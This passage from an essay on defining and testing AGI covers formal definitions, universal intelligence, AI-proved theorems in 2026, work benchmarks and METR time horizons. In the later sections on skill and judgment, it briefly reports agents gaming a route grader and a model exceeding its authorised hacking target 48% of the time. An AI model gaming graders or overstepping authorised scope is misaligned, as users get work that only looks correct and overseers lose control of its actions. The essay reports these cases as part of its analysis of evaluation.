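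Majumdar instead defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution *μ* over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. A system is an AGI if it satisfies nine conditions. The breadth condition, for example, requires the system to score at least *θ* with probability at least 1 − *δ* on a task drawn at random from *μ*. Other conditions concern learning, robustness and accurate confidence in its answers. Another condition is "autonomy", but Majumdar uses the word to mean pursuing goals without reprogramming, which is much less than Wolfendale means by it.

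The first result is that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the probability either on a task the system does well or on one it does badly. Another result is that a system's worst average score over all possible distributions equals its score on its worst task. Both results are correct, but they follow almost directly from the definition.

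Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can destroy a system's generality. The theorem does not support this, because it requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate *δ*. If a system may fail 5% of tasks and currently fails 1%, tasks that it always fails would have to make up more than about 4% of the new distribution to push it over the limit. A tiny change is enough only for a system already at the limit.

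A theorem about robustness has a similar problem. It implies that a system fails the condition if some change to the tasks lowers its performance on any positive share of them. But the condition allows failures at a rate *δ*, and the proof works only when *δ* is zero.

Majumdar's most ambitious result is that no computer program can always determine correctly, from a system's description, whether that system is an AGI. It follows that no system could reliably certify itself and all others. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which is about programs that may run forever. The theorem doesn't rule out a test with a finite list of tasks and a time limit, because a tester could run the system on every task. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for all possible systems, so people can still gather strong evidence about a particular one.

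Burnell and colleagues' stated aim suggests a reply to Majumdar, although they were not writing in response. They wanted a practical framework for evaluation, not the definitive account of cognition. A driving test is useful for deciding who should drive, even though it too depends on the choice of roads and the pass mark, and no theorem guarantees that someone who passes can handle every road.

Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI means little until someone specifies the tasks and the standard. His conclusion that predictions of when AGI will arrive lack formal meaning is true of many predictions, but not of Khoja's forecast for the AGI Score, because Khoja named a test and a threshold. DeepMind's protocol could support equally definite claims. But its tasks have to stay private to prevent cheating, so the public cannot see which distribution of tasks the results are relative to and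 has to trust the independent auditors.

### Measuring intelligence without people

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "Artificial General Intelligence" and co-wrote DeepMind's framework, once tried to measure intelligence without a human standard. Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, they pointed out that an IQ score only compares a person with a group, which would work badly for machines because some could be many orders of magnitude better than others and new technology would keep changing the group.

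They took a method from research on animals. Nobody can explain a task to a rat, so experimenters reward the behaviour they want. In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent acts in an environment, which returns observations and rewards, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) *V*(*π*, *ν*),

where the sum covers every computable environment *ν*, meaning every environment that a computer program could in principle simulate. *V*(*π*, *ν*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*ν*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) gives simpler environments more weight. If an agent scores 0.8 in an environment with a 3-bit description, that adds 0.8/8 = 0.1 to its intelligence. The same score in a 10-bit environment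 adds less than 0.001.

Legg and Hutter justified the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to measure decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. Occam's razor is about what to believe, and it isn't obvious why it should also determine how much each success counts. A program that simulated a hospital ward would be very long, so failing on that ward would barely lower an agent's score.

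The measure covers both theoretical and practical reasoning, because an agent has to work out what its environment is like to earn rewards. But the environment supplies the rewards, so the practical reasoning is instrumental, and an agent would gain nothing by asking whether the rewards were worth having.

No one can calculate the score exactly either, so no one can say exactly what a typical human would score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a test.

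A deeper problem with *K* is that a program's length depends on its language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine changes these lengths by at most a constant, but even 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. This does limited harm in pure prediction, because a predictor that starts with bad weights recovers after a limited number of extra mistakes.

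An agent that has to act may never recover from badly chosen weights, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under such weights and so has the highest possible universal intelligence. Suppose the reference machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain rule, such as always pressing the left button, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks the rule. AIXI keeps pressing the left button as long as this brings some reward. Because it never tries the right button, it never finds out that nothing bad would have happened.

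Leike and Hutter used this construction to show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different reference machine from AIXI's own. They also showed that any computable rule of behaviour, including always pressing left, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with a suitable reference machine. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

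These machines are contrived, and a sensible one might give a sensible ranking of agents, but this requires a criterion for which machines are sensible. One suggestion is to allow only machines that a standard machine can simulate with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice may matter in practice. They use the measure only as an informal guide, and say that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". This restriction would make the measure more relevant to the systems people build, but would also make human interests part of the standard again.

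## Mathematics in 2026 as a test of theoretical reasoning

Legg and Hutter's measure combines theoretical and practical reasoning in one number, so it cannot show how good a system is at finding out what is true. Testing that separately requires questions with checkable answers, some assurance that the system worked the answers out instead of remembering them, and people to compare it with. Mathematics meets these requirements unusually well. A computer can check a proof line by line, and a system cannot have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. If mathematicians have tried and failed to solve a problem for decades, their attempts provide the human comparison.

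AI systems produced a great deal of this kind of evidence in 2026, but it is much stronger for some parts of mathematicians' work than for others. That work includes answering questions that others set, proving conjectures, posing new questions and forming new concepts.

### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, but not that the theorem in the code is the one its author intended.

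Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would pass. The opposite mistake, a slip in translation that makes a theorem easier, is more dangerous because Lean could approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

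Even reading the statement of some recent results is a large job. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would usually have made the theorem false.

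Matching a formal statement to what mathematicians mean by it is itself theoretical reasoning, and people still did much of this matching in 2026.

### Answering a set question

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest part, has 48 private research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of them (13%) in one run in 2025. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about a year later.

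OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48, while Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. If Astra took the whole set, its score of 97.6% means it failed only about one problem, so it must have solved at least about 19 of the 20 that OpenAI did not have. OpenAI's access to the 28 would not by itself explain that result.

People thought of each problem, made sure it had a single checkable answer, and worked out that answer beforehand, so the AI only had to answer. The format also gives credit for a correct answer that rests on a bad argument, since the program compares only the final result. A proof of an open conjecture avoids that weakness because the computer checks the argument itself.

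### Proving an open conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that the model fully solved 63% of the 372. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Around 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but Xena notes that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

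The most important result in the release concerns the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Certain zeros of the zeta function, meaning inputs at which its value is zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that they are all on its centre line, at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none of these zeros has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below *x* therefore differs from the standard estimate by roughly *x*^(7/8) at most. The full hypothesis would lower the exponent to 1/2. For *x* = 10²⁴, that would reduce the possible error from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

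Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the full proof six weeks later, working with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed it the next day.

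OpenAI also proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists use theories of this type to describe the forces between particles. Five outside experts reviewed the proof before its release. In their statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer can check whether the proof is valid. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on. Existence is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the mass gap,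 is still open.

These examples are famous, so they might be unrepresentative. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and reports that mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most mentioned in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four.

Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard it is. They are still a reasonable guide to importance, because mathematicians often cite a conjecture when their own results depend on it. The 32 resolutions may represent fewer than 32 separate breakthroughs, since one proof can settle several related problems. Alpöge's code, for example, also proves a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by having language models compare them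 in pairs and judge which is more important. Leech and colleagues count 90 of these 500 problems in OpenAI's October release alone. The two ranking methods have little in common, so neither is likely to explain the surge.

Only a minority of the AI results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

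How much people contributed is harder to establish. At one extreme, *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes giving a model a link to an open problem, adding some encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. At the other extreme, a specialist chose the direction of the Riemann proof, so the result is good evidence of what Alpöge and Claude can do together but weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Outsiders cannot tell how much people contributed to most of OpenAI's October results, because the company published the prompts for only ten.

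The results also come from several systems, so no single model should get credit for all of them. OpenAI's solution of Navier–Stokes, another Millennium Prize problem, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. AGI Society points out that Astra only formalised and verified it.

### Posing a fruitful question

Anyone can produce an open problem. Tao (2026) gives the example of finding a digit of π beyond those already computed. Most such problems are not worth attention because they lead to no further insight, have no connection to other questions, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from attempting them. Tao worries that AI systems are using up the good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them, and compares this to a country running short of drinking water while surrounded by sea.

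The counts of solved problems cannot measure this ability, since they start from lists of existing problems, which people posed and often did more work to make usable. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some ambiguously worded, and Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for an online list (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Epoch AI has a separate collection of unsolved problems for AI systems and relied on mathematicians' opinions to grade them by significance (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*).

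An episode from August 2026 comes closer to what is needed. An Anthropic employee told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis." Claude failed, but it improved a longstanding lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), nobody had asked for this. Claude had moved from a problem it could not solve to one where it could make progress, which takes some judgment about what is worth trying. But mathematicians had posed the second problem long before, too.

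A tester could ask a system and a group of mathematicians to propose questions, mix the two sets, and have other mathematicians judge which they would like to work on. This would measure how promising the questions look, but finding out whether they are fruitful might take decades. The human minimum need not be high, since very few mathematicians pose a question that others remember.

Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He does not predict this future, and it is coherent only if progress requires more than proofs. Progress could stall, for example, because of a shortage of good questions.

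### Forming a new concept or theory

The proof of the weaker Riemann result did not need new concepts, although many mathematicians had expected that even this result would require them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Alexander Dunn, who helped to pioneer some of the techniques used, calling the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues add that the paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes and similar numbers, but presents its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

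For years, Roman Sauer had used a trick of replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding the trick in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions deeply creative.

Finding such a connection is creative by any ordinary standard, and most human proofs also combine known ideas. But solving a great problem turned out to be weaker evidence of concept formation than mathematicians had thought. Before 2026, someone who wanted to know, as Wolfendale does, whether a machine could invent a concept might have proposed a famous conjecture as the test, but a system has now passed a test of that kind without inventing a concept.

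The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may contain new concepts, but nobody knows yet. Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A proof of that length must contain many new definitions. A definition becomes a concept in the more interesting sense when it helps people or machines understand other things, rather than serving only one step of the proof. A researcher could look for definitions in the code that make proofs of unrelated theorems shorter. Until someone finds one, the 2026 results give little evidence either way about the ability to form such concepts.

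### Inquiry without a proof checker

Most reasoning about what is true is not mathematical. Suppose a survey finds that people who drink a lot of coffee have more heart attacks. The coffee might be harming them, heavy coffee drinkers might smoke more, or people with stressful jobs might both drink more coffee and have more heart attacks. All three explanations fit the survey, and if it did not cover smoking or work, no calculation from its data can distinguish between them.

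An investigator therefore has to decide what to find out next. She could compare coffee drinkers with non-drinkers among people who have never smoked. Randomly assigning people to drink coffee or not would be more informative, but slow and expensive. No program can certify her conclusion, and a later study may overturn it, which cannot happen to a proved theorem.

Yang–Mills theory illustrates the difference. The 2026 proof established that the theory is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show whether the theory describes nature. Physicists know about that from decades of experiments, and a system could have found the proof without being able to design any of them.

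People, too, can be good at one of these skills without being good at the other. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to scientists, writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, that a biologist's intuition for setting up a new experiment "feels like witchcraft". He adds that biologists see magic in the way mathematicians connect abstract objects.

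Searching for security flaws in software is an intermediate case, because an investigator can check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. AI systems have found many such flaws. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) attributes most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs, to work that credits AI. It attributes only a small share of the rise in Firefox and Microsoft products to such work. Databases of flaws that attackers have exploited are growing much more slowly than databases of all known flaws. Even where checking is easy, a count of discoveries can overstate the increase in important ones.

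### The artificial scientist

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett makes this wider kind of inquiry central to AGI, which he defines in a 2025 overview of the field as an artificial scientist, with intelligence defined as adaptation. A scientist needs mathematics, but also has to notice what current theories fail to explain, think of alternatives, and choose experiments that could distinguish between them. The proofs of 2026 are therefore evidence of one of the abilities an AGI needs under Bennett's definition.

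Kosmos, a system that Mitchener and colleagues described in late 2025, did more of the research itself. People gave it a research objective and a dataset. It then spent up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses before writing a report. Independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports accurate. The figure was about 86% for statements that came directly from data analysis, but only about 58% for those that interpreted the findings. One would expect this gap, because a reviewer can rerun an analysis but not an interpretation. Newer systems may well do better. Kosmos also worked on data that people had already collected, so its results show little about how well a system decides what to measure.

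A tester can examine that decision directly if she controls the world the system investigates. Suppose a simulated machine has eight parts, exactly one of which is faulty, and the system can test any group of parts to learn whether it contains the fault. Testing one part at a time may take seven tests, while testing half the parts that could still be faulty always takes three. The number of tests shows how well the system chooses, and people can do the same task for comparison.

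Such a test is fair, and it is easy to score because the tester has listed the possible faults and knows the answer. But real investigators often have to think of a possibility that nobody has listed. The more closely a test resembles real science, the less anyone can be sure of the right answer, and the more the score depends on expert judgment.

### Human level on which parts?

AI systems have now outdone every mathematician at proving certain theorems, but nobody has properly compared them with people at posing questions, forming concepts or choosing experiments. Whether they are at human level in theoretical cognition therefore depends on whether it is treated as one capacity or several. A system that is superhuman at proofs but poor at experiments would fail if these were separate capacities, but could still pass if they were averaged into a single score. The AGI Score averages in this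 way, so strong domains make up for weak ones.

The definition requires *s* ≥ *h* for every capacity, so it needs a list of capacities, and none of the frameworks so far provides a detailed enough one. The AGI Score gives ten points to mathematics and none specifically to choosing an experiment. Google DeepMind's profile has one faculty for reasoning and another for problem solving, and averaging within either could hide the same gap.

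Every part added to the list makes the standard harder for people to meet too. If the parts had correlations of 0.5 with each other, about 1 in 11 people would be above the median on all ten of DeepMind's faculties, and about 1 in 21 would be above the median on every part of a twenty-part list.

The length of the list matters less if the minimum is an ordinary adult's ability. Most adults have never proved a new theorem or formed a scientific theory, so a low score on those parts would not disqualify a system. Everyday competence would count for more than settling the Riemann hypothesis. For example, an ordinary adult whose lamp does not light will try another bulb, then another socket, and stop when she has found the cause.

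## Paid work as a test of practical reasoning

OpenAI's charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Paid work is a far more common human activity than proving theorems. It also tests practical reasoning more directly than a mathematics problem does, because the worker has to decide what to do, do it, and notice when something goes wrong.

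### What the charter's definition requires

The charter doesn't define "autonomous". The word presumably means that a system can work without someone supervising each step. Wolfendale uses "autonomy" for something much more demanding, the ability to question one's own motives. A system that makes few mistakes could still need close supervision. Suppose a bookkeeping program processes 95 out of 100 invoices correctly but doesn't indicate which five are wrong. Someone has to check all 100, so the program is automated but not very autonomous. In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems", and the bookkeeping program might satisfy their wording.

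"Most" could refer to hours or to pay. Suppose an economy has 60 builders, cleaners and carers who each earn $30,000 and 40 office workers who each earn $80,000, all working the same hours. A system that could do all of the office work and nothing else would cover 40% of the work by hours but 64% by pay.

Pay also changes once machines can do the work. If competition between AI companies cut the price of the office work by three quarters, that work would make up only 31% of the total value. The system would then no longer count as an AGI, even though it had lost no ability. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to value the work at the prices of a particular date.

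"Economically valuable" leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, however much reasoning it takes. The phrase also covers physical work, which definitions based on cognition mostly leave out. "Outperform" could mean working better, faster or more cheaply. A translation system that is slightly worse than a professional but costs a hundredth as much might take most of the professional's customers.

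### The contract with Microsoft

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received commercial rights to its technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term that would void those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when that had happened, although OpenAI stood to gain from ending Microsoft's rights.

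The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Accountants can apply this test, but profit depends on much besides a system's ability. If three companies had equally capable systems, competition might keep each one's profits far below $100 billion.

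In a joint statement in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). As TechRadar put it, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. The panel dealt with the conflict of interest, but the statement did not explain what standard the experts would apply, so they would still have had to decide what "most" meant.

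The panel never had to rule. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. According to The Decoder, the amendment removed the AGI clause. Whether or not anyone builds an AGI, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays Microsoft royalties through 2030.

The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, since the amendment also lets OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. But they tried a board, a profit figure and a panel before settling on fixed dates, which suggests that AGI was hard to use as a contract term. Its vagueness was only part of the problem. Many contracts require "reasonable efforts", which is also vague, but courts can apply it by comparing earlier cases. No one had ever ruled on whether a system was an AGI, and the two companies had opposite interests in the answer.

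### Tests of computer work

Researchers have tried to test work more directly by giving AI agents whole tasks on a computer. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 such tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, operating an old reimbursement website, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and tracing the order through email and a bank account. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking a simulated user, a program with limited knowledge of the task.

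A grading program checks the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent in the original study, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available points but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Such a gap is natural in long tasks. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about a quarter of its tasks (0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25). For an employer, a claim that is 95% correct may be no better than a missing one, because the finance department will send it back.

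Agents' Last Exam covers more occupations. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as a set of more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. Agents use real software, and graders compare the agents' output files with hidden reference answers. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model at the centre of the September 2026 claims about AGI, gives results for both benchmarks and for AutomationBench, another test of professional work.

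| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks that work offline (partial score) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |

Progress on AutomationBench is rapid. Astra scored more than twice as high as OpenAI's previous model. But none of these percentages measures how much of the economy's work a system can do. Small teams chose the tasks, and they were limited to ones that a grader could score. About 90% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* came from trained annotators who learned about each field from online tutorials, documentation and the software itself. The results are good evidence about computer tasks of this kind, but a poor basis for deciding whether a system can do "most" work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark samples tasks from many occupations, but the company reported no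 GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

### How reliable must a worker be?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the model itself is usually several times faster. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

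To calculate the horizons, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Together these figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. The same curve then gives horizons for stricter standards.

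| Required success rate | Longest task GPT-5 can do |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and METR warns that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But the general pattern matters for AGI because whether a program qualifies depends on the success rate required. Suppose a company wants a program that does one-hour jobs. On this curve, GPT-5 succeeds at about 66% of them, so it qualifies if the company requires 50% but not if it requires 80%. A company that can quickly detect and discard bad results might accept 66%, but one that makes software for hospital drug pumps would need a much higher rate.

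Retrying a task helps less than the success rates suggest. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where retrying helps.

Applying the charter's definition also requires knowing how often people succeed, which a time horizon does not measure. METR bases its human times on successful attempts, so a task counts as a one-hour task even if many people failed it. If skilled people completed only 60% of one-hour tasks, a system that completed 66% would outperform them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

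METR's human testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without knowing the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the software would often finish sooner, so a system could outperform METR's testers but do worse than the employees it was meant to replace.

Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5, but the estimates have also become more uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then, and in November 2026 it published results on a larger set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6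 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The same proportional increase in how long a task takes humans can add much more difficulty for AI systems at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the time horizon a weaker measure of how far a model is from human level, but a long horizon is still evidence that a model can do long tasks.

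### Skill and judgment

A good worker has both the skill to carry out an assigned task well and the judgment to know when to ask, when to stop, and which tasks are worth doing. The tests above measure mostly skill, but some of the failures in *OSWorld 2.0* were failures of judgment. Agents operated the software well, but guessed when they should have asked the user, missed messages that arrived during the task, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. OpenAI says that Astra shows better judgment, asking questions when the answer could change the outcome and waiting for the user before making consequential decisions.

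METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. They did see improvement over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

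The gap probably exists because developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer. A program can check whether code runs, but people may need months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. If this is right, better ways to reward good choices could shrink the gap.

There is a similar gap in ordinary office work. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 as "a new standard for professional work" (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The same month, Hong (2026) tested it and five other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). These employees are specialists, so a model could fall short of that standard and still outperform most people at most jobs.

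An agent that runs a business has to make more choices of its own. In 2026 the company Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and the shop lost money. The loss is weak evidence of poor judgment, because many new shops with human managers lose money too. Assessing the agent would require comparing its decisions, such as whether it overstocked goods that were not selling, with those of people running similar shops. Even a profit would mainly be evidence of instrumental reasoning, since the company had already decided that the agent should run a shop.

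Cheating shows the difference between skill and judgment more clearly, because it can take considerable skill. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the places along the way, so an agent could get full marks with a driving route. An agent that did this deliberately would have reasoned well about how to satisfy the grader, but not about what the user wanted. Cheating also makes skill harder to measure. Before METR calculates a time horizon, several people have to review the runs in which the model may have cheated and correct the scores where necessary.

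Good conduct is harder to interpret. In an OpenAI hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An employer would value such a large improvement, but a system might stay within its limits because it understands the reasons for them or because training has made it follow rules. To tell which, a tester would need cases where following the rule is the wrong choice. For instance, an agent told not to touch the company's payment system might discover that the system is paying a fraudster. An employee with good judgment would at least call someone immediately.

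### Choosing ends

Benchmarks of work test how well an agent chooses means to a goal that the benchmark's designers have already set. The designers have to fix the goal in advance because they can't score the agent without deciding what counts as success. The agent therefore gets no credit for asking whether the goal is a good one, and harder tasks would not change this. Someone who thinks that practical cognition includes choosing ends needs a different kind of test.

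Some paid work includes choosing ends. Head teachers, charity trustees and government ministers decide what their organisations should try to achieve. But a system could do most economically valuable work without being able to do these jobs, so the charter's definition does not require the ability to choose ends. This fits OpenAI's view that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing".

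Suppose a tester asks a system how a clinic should spend $200,000. The clinic could shorten waiting times for thousands of patients with minor complaints, or start home visits for 50 people who are dying. The tester can check whether the system estimates the costs correctly and notices who would benefit. But experienced managers who agree on these points may still disagree about what the clinic should do. If the tester marks one choice as correct, she measures whether the system shares her values.

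People often assess each other's judgment without first agreeing on ethics. An employer deciding whom to promote looks at how candidates handled difficult decisions, including what they noticed, whom they consulted and whether their reasons made sense. She can respect a candidate's decision even if she would have made a different one.

Courts can similarly judge a decision against a minimum standard, without having to identify the best choice. In English law, a doctor is not negligent in treating a patient if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. American courts generally do not hold company directors liable for a decision that turned out badly if they were honest, well informed and free of conflicts of interest.

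A tester could use the same approach by giving the clinic's problem to a system and to several experienced managers, removing the names from their answers, and asking other managers which answers fall below an acceptable standard. A minimum standard is enough because the definition of AGI requires only human-level reasoning. The tester would also have to watch what the system does, because a system can give good reasons and still act badly, as when a model in the farm-building game identified its mistake and then carried on.

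This reply works well for choices within a role, but less well for deeper ones, such as whether the role is worth filling. Courts assume that doctors should care for their patients and that directors should serve their company. A system could satisfy every such court without ever reasoning about whether the role was worthwhile. People sometimes do reason about this, as when they leave a career they have come to think is pointless. A tester could still check whether such a decision took account of the facts and the person's other commitments, but there would be less agreement about which decisions are acceptable.

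### How the definition changes the forecast

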